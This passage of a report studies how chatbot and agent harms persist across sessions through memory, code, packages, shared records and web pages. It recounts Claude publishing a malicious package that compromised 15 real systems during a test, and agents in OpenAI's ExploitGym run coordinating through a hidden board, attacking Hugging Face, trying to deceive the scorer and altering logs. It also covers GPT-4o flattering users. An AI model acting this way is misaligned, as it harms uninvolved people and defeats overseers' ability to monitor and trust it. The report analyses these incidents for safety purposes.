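Developers can limit these effects by filtering out AI text, adding new human data and choosing feedback more carefully. Each works better on some problems than on others.

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists identifying synthetic content as one way to reduce collapse, but one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. If AI text made up 24% of a collection, a filter that caught 15% of it and removed nothing else would leave a collection that was still 21% AI text. More aggressive filters would also remove human writing that resembles a model's. Filtering out objectionable content can't stop subliminal learning, because the text that causes it contains none. Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's would probably do more to prevent it.

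*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews research in which regularly adding new human data prevents collapse, as including a share of original samples did for the bell curve. New human data helps less against lock-in. If a chatbot convinces a woman that antibiotics cure colds and she writes a blog post about it herself, a developer who collects her post gets new human data that contains the model's mistake. To correct such errors, developers need to train models on evidence that doesn't depend on what models have told people, such as the results of clinical trials.

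Better feedback is the most direct remedy for the problem with GPT-4o. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. In its first account, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change should help with advice that people come to regret. It would help less with a man who still believes, a year later, that the chatbot was right about his discovery in physics, because somebody who knows physics has to check the answer to catch that error.

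## Actions and records that outlast a conversation

Files, code and web pages can carry the effects of one session into another, even if the provider keeps no memory of the session and never trains on it. An agent can edit a file in seconds, and any other model with access can read it a minute later, while training a new model can take months.

### How a tool call leaves something behind

A language model only produces text, so the software around it has to turn some of that text into actions. The developer gives the model a list of tools for tasks such as reading files, editing them and running commands. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The model then writes its next request, and the process repeats until it finishes the task.

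If w is the state of everything the tools can reach, such as the files in a software project, a tool call in one session changes w to w′. In a later session the user types q, and the software reads some of the files, R(w′), into the context window. The answer then comes from P(y | q, R(w′), θ, s). The model is still stateless, just as it is when a memory feature supplies notes. Those notes usually belong to one account, but many people may share a project's files and open them with different companies' models.

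Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a download button to an open-source photo album. The agent writes code that takes a file name from the visitor and returns that file from the photo folder. It doesn't check for "../", which means "go up one folder", so a visitor who asks for "../passwords.txt" gets a file the owner never meant to share. The button works, and the developer accepts the change.

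A month later, another developer asks a different company's agent to add a feature that lets visitors download whole albums. This agent searches the project for similar code, finds the download button and copies its approach, so the new feature also lacks the check. The project then releases a new version, and 2,000 people install it on their own servers.

Neither model has any record of the other's session, yet the harm compounds because the flaw in the button led to the flaw in the album download. The harm is also harder to remove than it was to create. Someone who repairs the button may not notice the copied flaw in the album download, and even after the project corrects both, each server remains exposed until its owner installs the update.

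### Whether agents copy the flaws they find

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether coding agents copy insecure code already in a project. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error that could crash the program. At each place they deleted the code and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure or mostly insecure. An answer counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error no longer did so.

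All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 35.4 percentage points on average. The share of secure answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. Instructions changed the size of the gap but didn't close it.

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
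| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

These gaps are probably larger than in most programming work, because Sun and colleagues chose places with a known flaw and similar code nearby. In another 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones they didn't need to use. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure answers by 3.4 percentage points and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, so agents spread good code as well as bad.

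Sun and colleagues argue that copying could become a cycle, in which each new flaw gives later agents another bad example. They tested only one step, but their figures allow a rough estimate of where the cycle would lead. Let f be the insecure share of similar code in a project. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote insecure code 9% of the time when the similar code was secure and 58% of the time when it was insecure. If this rate rises linearly with f, new code is insecure with probability 0.09 + 0.49f. The share stops changing when f equals this probability, at f = 0.09/0.51, or about 18%.

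On this estimate, copying would roughly double the long-run share of insecure code, from 9% to 18%. A project that began with only insecure examples would slowly improve towards the same 18%. Even at a steady 18%, the number of flaws would rise as the project grew. But the straight line is a guess. If agents tend to follow whichever pattern is more common, a project with mostly insecure examples could stay that way until someone repaired them.

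### How often AI-written code is flawed

Estimates of how often AI writes insecure code range widely, mainly because researchers test different things. Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools, gives models programming tasks where it is easy to introduce a vulnerability. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that models chose the insecure method 45% of the time in Veracode's 2025 tests. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports a failure rate of 44%, and 32% for the best model on its latest leaderboard.

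Those tests include no reminder about security and no human review. A one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice substantially improved the results in Sun and colleagues' web tasks when there was no existing code to copy. Veracode's rates are therefore better evidence of what models do by default than of how much insecure code reaches users.

Published code seems to contain fewer flaws. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) analysed 7,703 files on the code-sharing site GitHub that named an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, as their source, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. However, developers had used AI to write documentation in 39% of the files. If none of those files had an identifiable vulnerability, about 20% of the others did.

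*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 300,000 AI-written commits, or saved sets of changes, in over 6,000 GitHub projects to find out what happens to flaws over time. The researchers ran automated checks on the code just before and just after each commit. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. But 89.3% of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong or insecure.

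Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still present in the latest versions of the projects. This suggests that most problems eventually disappear, either because someone fixes them or because the code around them changes. Recent problems have had less time to disappear, so the share that remains may end up lower. In one example, GitHub's Copilot assistant wrote a command in a way that could let an attacker run their own commands, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed the risk.

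Some flaws get into released software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 publicly reported vulnerabilities that it traced to AI-written code between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The monthly number rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

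The rise doesn't show that models are writing worse code, since developers may be using them more. The count is also incomplete. Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number is five to ten times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, one of the programs Mao and colleagues used to test agents' notes. OpenClaw seems to be largely AI-written and has more than 300 security advisories, but his team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of those advisories. None of these counts measures how many people attackers harmed through the flaws.

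### A malicious package that escaped from a test

An agent can also cause lasting damage by publishing something itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test.

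In the test environment, Claude found instructions telling the company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It opened an email account, used it to register with the real PyPI registry, and published a malicious package under the missing name. Attackers can do the same with package names that models invent. Early in the run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that everything was a simulation.

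The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security software removed the package, which prevented new downloads but could not undo what had already happened on the 15 systems.

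This was an accident during a test, and the model ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the model did. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the risk from ordinary use, but it had real victims, most of whom presumably had no connection with the test.

### What a shared record made possible

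When agents can read one another's messages, one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate by creating folders in a shared store of software packages and using the folder names as messages.

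METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board by 13 July. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

The board let an agent pass its work to a successor. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the board after concluding that its own task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 posted its notes for the newcomer. The newcomer skipped an inspection that the notes recorded as finished, then began assigning work to others. Of the 30 agents METR sampled, nine had received assignments that originated with the newcomer, some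 of them through other agents.

Agents could also use other agents' discoveries. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. After another agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds stopped their other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

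Messages stayed on the board when agents stopped or lost part of their history. Some agents that were about to submit their answers left scripts to post updates to the board on how the scoring software behaved afterwards. The system also sometimes reset an agent's container, the isolated space in which it worked. This returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but it and other agents could still read its posts.

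Habits spread in the same way. One agent created the first personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea independently, and others copied it. Agents that rediscovered the board after 13 July adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had devised. The record also connected different models, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

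The board also preserved a mistake. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and METR understands that they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but newcomers read on the board that it did, so agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

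Deleting a record may not prevent agents from creating another. In June, agents had been exchanging messages in the same package store. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store, erasing everything they had posted, and restarted its experiments the next day. By the following afternoon, agents were communicating again. They had no memory of the old messages, but they had similar weights and tasks, and access to the same kind of store.

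It's unclear how much the cooperation helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, and they sometimes overwrote one another's work. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and caught it making errors, so smaller details could be wrong.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and many of the agents had impossible tasks and enough budget to run for days. Ordinary agents can still leave records for one another, for example in project files or shared documents. These records are often useful because they save later agents from repeating work. They can also pass on a wrong conclusion to agents that have no way of knowing how the earlier agent reached it.

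### Text that models find on the web

The agents' mistake about the scorer began with a published paper, and a chatbot with live search can pick up errors from the web in much the same way. When a user asks a question, the software queries a search engine and puts text from some of the results into the context window. A page published this morning can therefore affect an answer this afternoon, before any developer has included it in training data.

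Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his town's tap water contains lead, and he posts the answer on his blog. Four other sites copy it. When a neighbour asks a different chatbot about the water, its search returns all five pages. If it treats them as independent reports instead of tracing the claim to its source, it will count one mistake five times.

Someone who wants to spread a false story can create the copies deliberately. This is easiest on subjects that few people have written about, because the planted pages have little competition in search results. A story about a little-known local official would need far fewer pages than one about a president.

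Statelessness makes one part of this harm easier to reverse. If the false pages disappear from the search results, the chatbot's next answer no longer draws on them, whereas a model that learned the story in training would need retraining or some other correction. But removing the pages doesn't change the minds of people who have already read them, and the neighbour may have posted the chatbot's answer elsewhere.

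People can publish instructions for a chatbot as well as facts. One user in Moore and colleagues' logs carried such instructions, a "personality" text, from chat to chat. If someone posts a text like this on a forum, strangers can paste it into their own chats, and some may post revised versions. The texts people most want to share would spread furthest, whether or not they help readers. The logs don't show how often such texts pass between people or how much harm they do.

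### What people can stop or undo

How much people can repair depends mostly on how far the effects have travelled.

| What the session left behind | What people can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code, not yet released | Restore the earlier version | Copies of the flaw in other parts of the project |
| Faulty code in a released program | Publish a corrected version | Installed copies that nobody updates |
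| A malicious package | Remove it and change exposed passwords | Data that the package has already sent out |
| Messages between agents | Delete them and stop the agents | Damage that the agents have already done |
| A false web page | Correct it or take it down | Copies on other sites, and readers' beliefs |

Restricting an AI system's permissions can stop an action before it has any effect. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find a project's original code online in half of its attempts, but failed each time because the researchers had blocked network access. A developer can similarly let an agent edit files but require a person to approve anything it publishes. Approval takes time, and a restriction only works if it is really in place. Anthropic wrongly believed one was in place during its test.

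Version control makes faulty code easier to undo. Most software projects keep a history of every commit, so a developer can see when a line was added and restore the earlier version. Liu and colleagues used these histories to trace 484,366 problems to the commits that introduced them. A person's beliefs have no comparable history. If a woman believes that antibiotics cure colds, neither she nor a researcher can look up the conversation that convinced her unless she kept it, and nobody can restore her earlier opinion.

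However, the history doesn't always show whether a person or a model wrote the code. As Zhao found with OpenClaw, developers may remove the signs of AI use. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of coding agents' role in fixing published vulnerabilities, warns that a project's use of an agent doesn't prove that the agent wrote a particular change.

Human review can catch a flaw before release, but reviewers may not look closely or may have too much code to check. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary. In one of Anthropic's projects, Liu and colleagues counted 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines within a few weeks, which they thought was too much for people to have reviewed thoroughly.

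Asking the same model to check its code may help. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the flawed code they had just written contained any bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They rarely mentioned it unprompted. Developers could easily add such a check, but the researchers asked only about flawed code, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly report bugs in sound code.

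Logs let people reconstruct what happened even when nobody noticed at the time. METR could trace almost any message on the agents' board to the agent that wrote it. But agents can interfere with logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. METR found only small tests of this trick but could not rule out subtler uses.

Logs can also go unread for months. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, but the company found all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and neither had noticed.

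## Detecting harm that no single conversation shows

When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, someone who reads its log can usually find the break-in. Harm that builds up over many conversations may leave no log that looks wrong. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a user who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals and is told each time that the other person is probably just busy. Over several weeks, this reasonable answer can keep her from accepting that the other person isn't interested.

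Detecting harm can depend on when a user's messages were sent as well as what they say. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at Google, compares two users who each show signs of mental health trouble ten times. The one who does so within a single conversation may simply be curious about the subject, while the one who does so once a week for ten weeks is more worrying. The two could write much the same words, so a test that ignores dates would not distinguish them.

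### What each kind of harm requires

To detect additive harm, researchers need to count failures in a very large sample. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000 and an update raises that rate by a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 16 million conversations from before the update and 16 million from after it. A large provider may have that many within a day, but outsiders have far fewer. The public release of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, contains 3.2 million user messages.

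Detecting compounding harm requires measuring the same people repeatedly. In the formula x(t+1) = r·x(t) + d, a test of single answers can at best estimate d, the harm each session adds, but not r, how much of the earlier harm persists or spreads. A single later measurement doesn't separate r from d either, because different combinations of them can give the same total early on.

| Harm added per session (d) | r | Total after 3 sessions | After 12 | After 50 |
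|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.86 | 1.05 | 2.7 | 13.7 | 180 |

A researcher who checked only after the third session would think the two cases equally serious. Measuring different people each time wouldn't be enough, because the average can stay steady while some people recover and others get worse.

Correlated failures make a large test less informative than it looks. If the failures in n answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1 for questions about the same medicine, as in the example of the wrong dose. Then 1,000 answers about one medicine are worth about ten independent ones. Ten answers about each of 100 medicines are worth about 526, if mistakes about different medicines are independent. To find errors that several companies' models share, researchers must also ask all the models the same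 questions and compare the wrong answers.

### Tests built from real conversations

Two recent benchmarks use messages that real people sent to chatbots. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models encourage unhealthy attachment. It contains 322 opening messages from WildChat that had led at least one older model to behave badly, plus 647 messages that language models had rewritten to make bad behaviour more likely. It checks each reply against the relevant rules from a list of nine, making 3,147 checks in all. The rules forbid such things as unrequested flattery, claims to have feelings, and tactics that prolong the conversation.

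The results vary widely across 26 models. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, compared with 67.3% for Grok-3 nineteen months earlier. GPT-6 Astra broke them in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general index of capability. The most common failures overall were offering the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships and failing to say that it is an AI when a user seems to think it is a person. Models broke each of these rules in 63% of the relevant checks. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that tend to cause trouble.

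They also tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these, compared with 32% of the opening messages. Part of the increase comes from giving the model several chances to fail in each conversation. The benchmark doesn't cover longer use, and it leaves out some of the safeguards that Huang and colleagues recommend for longer use, such as helping users limit their time. A broken rule is only a sign of risk, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone is worse off.

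*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer conversations. Its 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, come from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The logs are from the same collection as the earlier study of 19 users. At each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A language model then checks that reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

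| Replies from | Share with delusion-related behaviour | Share discouraging harm, where relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

The improvement is real but smaller than this comparison suggests. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, but when Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o again on the same messages, it showed delusion-related behaviour only 50.3% of the time. They expected a drop because they had picked excerpts where the chatbot behaved badly, and a second try would often go better by chance. The original product may also have had memories or standing instructions that the test lacks. The 50.3% is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4.

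Longer transcripts made the replies worse, which a developer who tests only short conversations would miss. Replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the input. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour.

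DelusionEval can't show whether a better model would have prevented a spiral, because the user's messages never change. Even if the new model's reply to the third message would have calmed a user, the fourth message in the test is still the one she wrote to the old chatbot. The test also leaves out memory features and, like the earlier study, includes only people who came forward after being harmed.

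### Following people over time

Mitchell and colleagues propose studying a chatbot as an intervention, like a drug, by measuring what happens to the people who use it. They compare three ways to collect evidence. Randomized trials can establish causes, but participants drop out and may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their chats. Field studies capture ordinary use, but other events in people's lives make it hard to identify the cause of a change, and companies hold most of the data. Simulated users put nobody at risk, but over long periods they drift into unrealistic behaviour, and they can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

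Most of the outcomes they want to track already have tested questionnaires, including loneliness, dependence, mental effort and satisfaction with life. Filling these in every week is a burden, so some researchers use software to estimate the same things from what people write. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations at present. A user who never mentions being lonely may still be lonely. If she picks up the chatbot's phrases, the change in her writing could also look like a change in her mood.

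Anderson and colleagues suggest asking consenting users, days or weeks after a conversation, whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. They want providers to offer an optional mode trained and tested on such outcomes. This feedback is difficult to train on because it is rare and late. If a man regrets leaving his job after 200 messages of encouragement, his regret doesn't show which replies to change. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict the outcome partway through a conversation. Its predictions could guide training much sooner, but someone would first have to show that they were accurate.

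### A trial that could isolate memory

The trials that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted three to twelve weeks. A six-month trial could make the comparison that Fang and colleagues' trial could not, by randomly assigning volunteers to a chatbot with memory, the same chatbot without it, or no chatbot. The model would have to stay the same throughout, or an update could look like an effect of memory.

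Comparing the first two groups would show what memory adds. Comparing the second and third would show how a chatbot without memory affects people who return to it, including any harm that carries over between conversations only in their own minds.

Researchers would survey everyone before the trial, every month during it, and three months after it ended, to see how much of any effect persisted. The main outcomes could be loneliness, contact with other people, dependence on the chatbot, sleep, and progress towards a goal each person chose at the start. To study false beliefs, the researchers could ask people how sure they were of several claims that experts can check, including some they had raised themselves.

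Participants would soon notice whether their chatbot had memory, so their expectations could affect their answers. Reports from friends or relatives, collected with the participants' consent, would help reduce this problem. People in the group without memory could also paste in old chats, and people in the group without a chatbot could secretly use one. The researchers should record this where they can, but still compare everyone according to their assigned group, because moving people between groups would undo the random assignment.

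Detecting an average effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 people per group at the end of the trial. Only 39% of participants finished Fang and colleagues' trial. At that rate, researchers would have to enrol about 12,000 people.

Dropout can also bias the result. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot with memory and 1,000 use one without it, and the first harms 100 people while the second harms 60. Half of the people harmed in the memory group leave the trial, and a fifth of everyone else leaves too. Among those who remain, the rates of harm are 6.5% with memory and 6.0% without it, so the measured difference is only 0.5 percentage points when the real one is 4. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who have stopped using the chatbot, and pay them for responding.

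Random assignment wouldn't eliminate self-selection. Participants would still choose how long to talk, so a comparison of heavy and light users could mislead, as in earlier trials. The people most attached to their chatbots might also refuse to risk six months without one. For them, researchers could randomize only whether memory was on.

The people at most risk are the hardest to study because there are so few of them. If 1% of participants were vulnerable to delusions, each group of 1,600 would contain about 16 of them. Suppose memory doubled their chance of a crisis from 10% to 20%. Researchers would expect about two crises in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the doubling would take about 200 vulnerable people in each group. Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people would make the trial smaller, but it would raise serious ethical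 problems and require clinicians and a rule for stopping early. Alternatively, a provider could turn memory on or off at random for a very large number of new users who had agreed to take part, and follow them with short surveys.

### Privacy against detection

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she can't sleep and on Wednesday that she has given away her dog. On Friday she asks how to write a will. Each message is ordinary, but together they might worry a friend. A system without memory between sessions can't connect them, and connecting them would require keeping a record of some of the most private things she has said.

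Youth AI Safety Institute testers found that, within a single session, Claude often takes earlier signs of distress into account when a user later asks something that seems harmless. OpenAI now carries some signals from one session to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says that ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. Looking at each conversation separately can also miss misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a message that seems harmless alone may fit a more worrying pattern.

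In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 36% to 50%, which would leave half of responses unsafe, or from 65% to 90%, which would leave a tenth unsafe. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes. ChatGPT can use the notes even if the user has switched memory off, so a mistake could affect its answers to someone who thinks it keeps nothing from her earlier conversations.

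Relying on history can also make a system miss an emergency. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which can notify parents when a chat suggests danger. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts. They received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but the older accounts may have differed in other ways. To check, testers could create matching accounts, give a random half a sensitive history, and send the same message from all of them.

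Detection also invades the privacy of people who are in no danger. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in serious decline, and software flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 who need help and 9,990 who don't. If people review every flagged case, they will look into the private lives of about eleven users who are fine for each one who needs help. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, which lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to alert if she seems likely to harm herself, uses human reviewers. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm*, the friend receives a warning but no transcript. The user still has no such privacy from OpenAI's reviewers.

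Some methods let researchers count cases of harm while protecting privacy. Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves her device. Suppose every user's device reports whether she has shown signs of distress this week. Half the time it sends the true answer, and otherwise it sends a yes or no at random. The method works well for measuring harm across a population. If 1% of a million users are distressed, a researcher can estimate that percentage to within about 0.2 points. But a yes from any one device means only a 3% chance that its owner is distressed, so the method is almost useless for identifying a particular person who needs help.

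A record that stays under the user's control might help. Software on the user's phone could compare sessions without sending them to the provider, and show any warning only to the user. Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode that would watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. The assistant would then slow the conversation down, tell the user about the pattern, and suggest outside help if things got worse. They answer the privacy objection by making the mode optional and collecting as little data as possible. They add that providers already train on measures such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking the results. But someone who is sure he has made a great discovery may never turn on an optional system, or may dismiss its warnings.

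A user who gives up the benefit of an assistant's memory may also still not have complete privacy. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers harm that spreads through many uses of a model, and its definition of systemic risk does not require the model to have a memory. A systemic risk, as *Article 55* uses the term, must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

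The definition includes reach, so a small chance of harm in each conversation could matter legally if enough people use the model. The Act also defines risk in general as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. But the requirement about high-impact capabilities may exclude some of these harms. Small, cheap models can flatter people too, so a provider could argue that flattery isn't specific to the most capable models.

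Providers of models with systemic risk have had extra duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must notify the Commission and evaluate their models. *Article 55* also requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Until the EU publishes a common standard, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice.

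Article 55's duty to assess risks covers the use of a model as well as its development, so it could include effects on people who keep returning for months. But it doesn't require providers to follow the same users over time. Incident reports would also miss much of this harm because, unlike a cyberattack, a man's slow loss of touch with his friends may never involve a specific event that anyone would report.

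### A safeguard for each channel

A provider would need several kinds of safeguard to cover every channel, because a safeguard that works for one channel may do nothing for another. For example, deleting a false memory note doesn't repair code that an agent has already published.

| Channel | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mind and life | Optional surveys of the same people over several months | People in the most trouble may not take part |
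| Memory features | Notes that record who made a claim and any objection to it | The model may still follow the claim |
| The number of conversations | Counts from large random samples, with human checks | Counts don't show who was harmed |
| Errors shared by every copy | Tests on many subjects, checked against sources other than language models | Nobody can test every subject |
| Training data | Tests for flattery that don't rely on users' ratings | Experts have to judge the answers |
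| Tools that act on the world | Human approval before an agent publishes anything | Reviewers may approve without reading closely |
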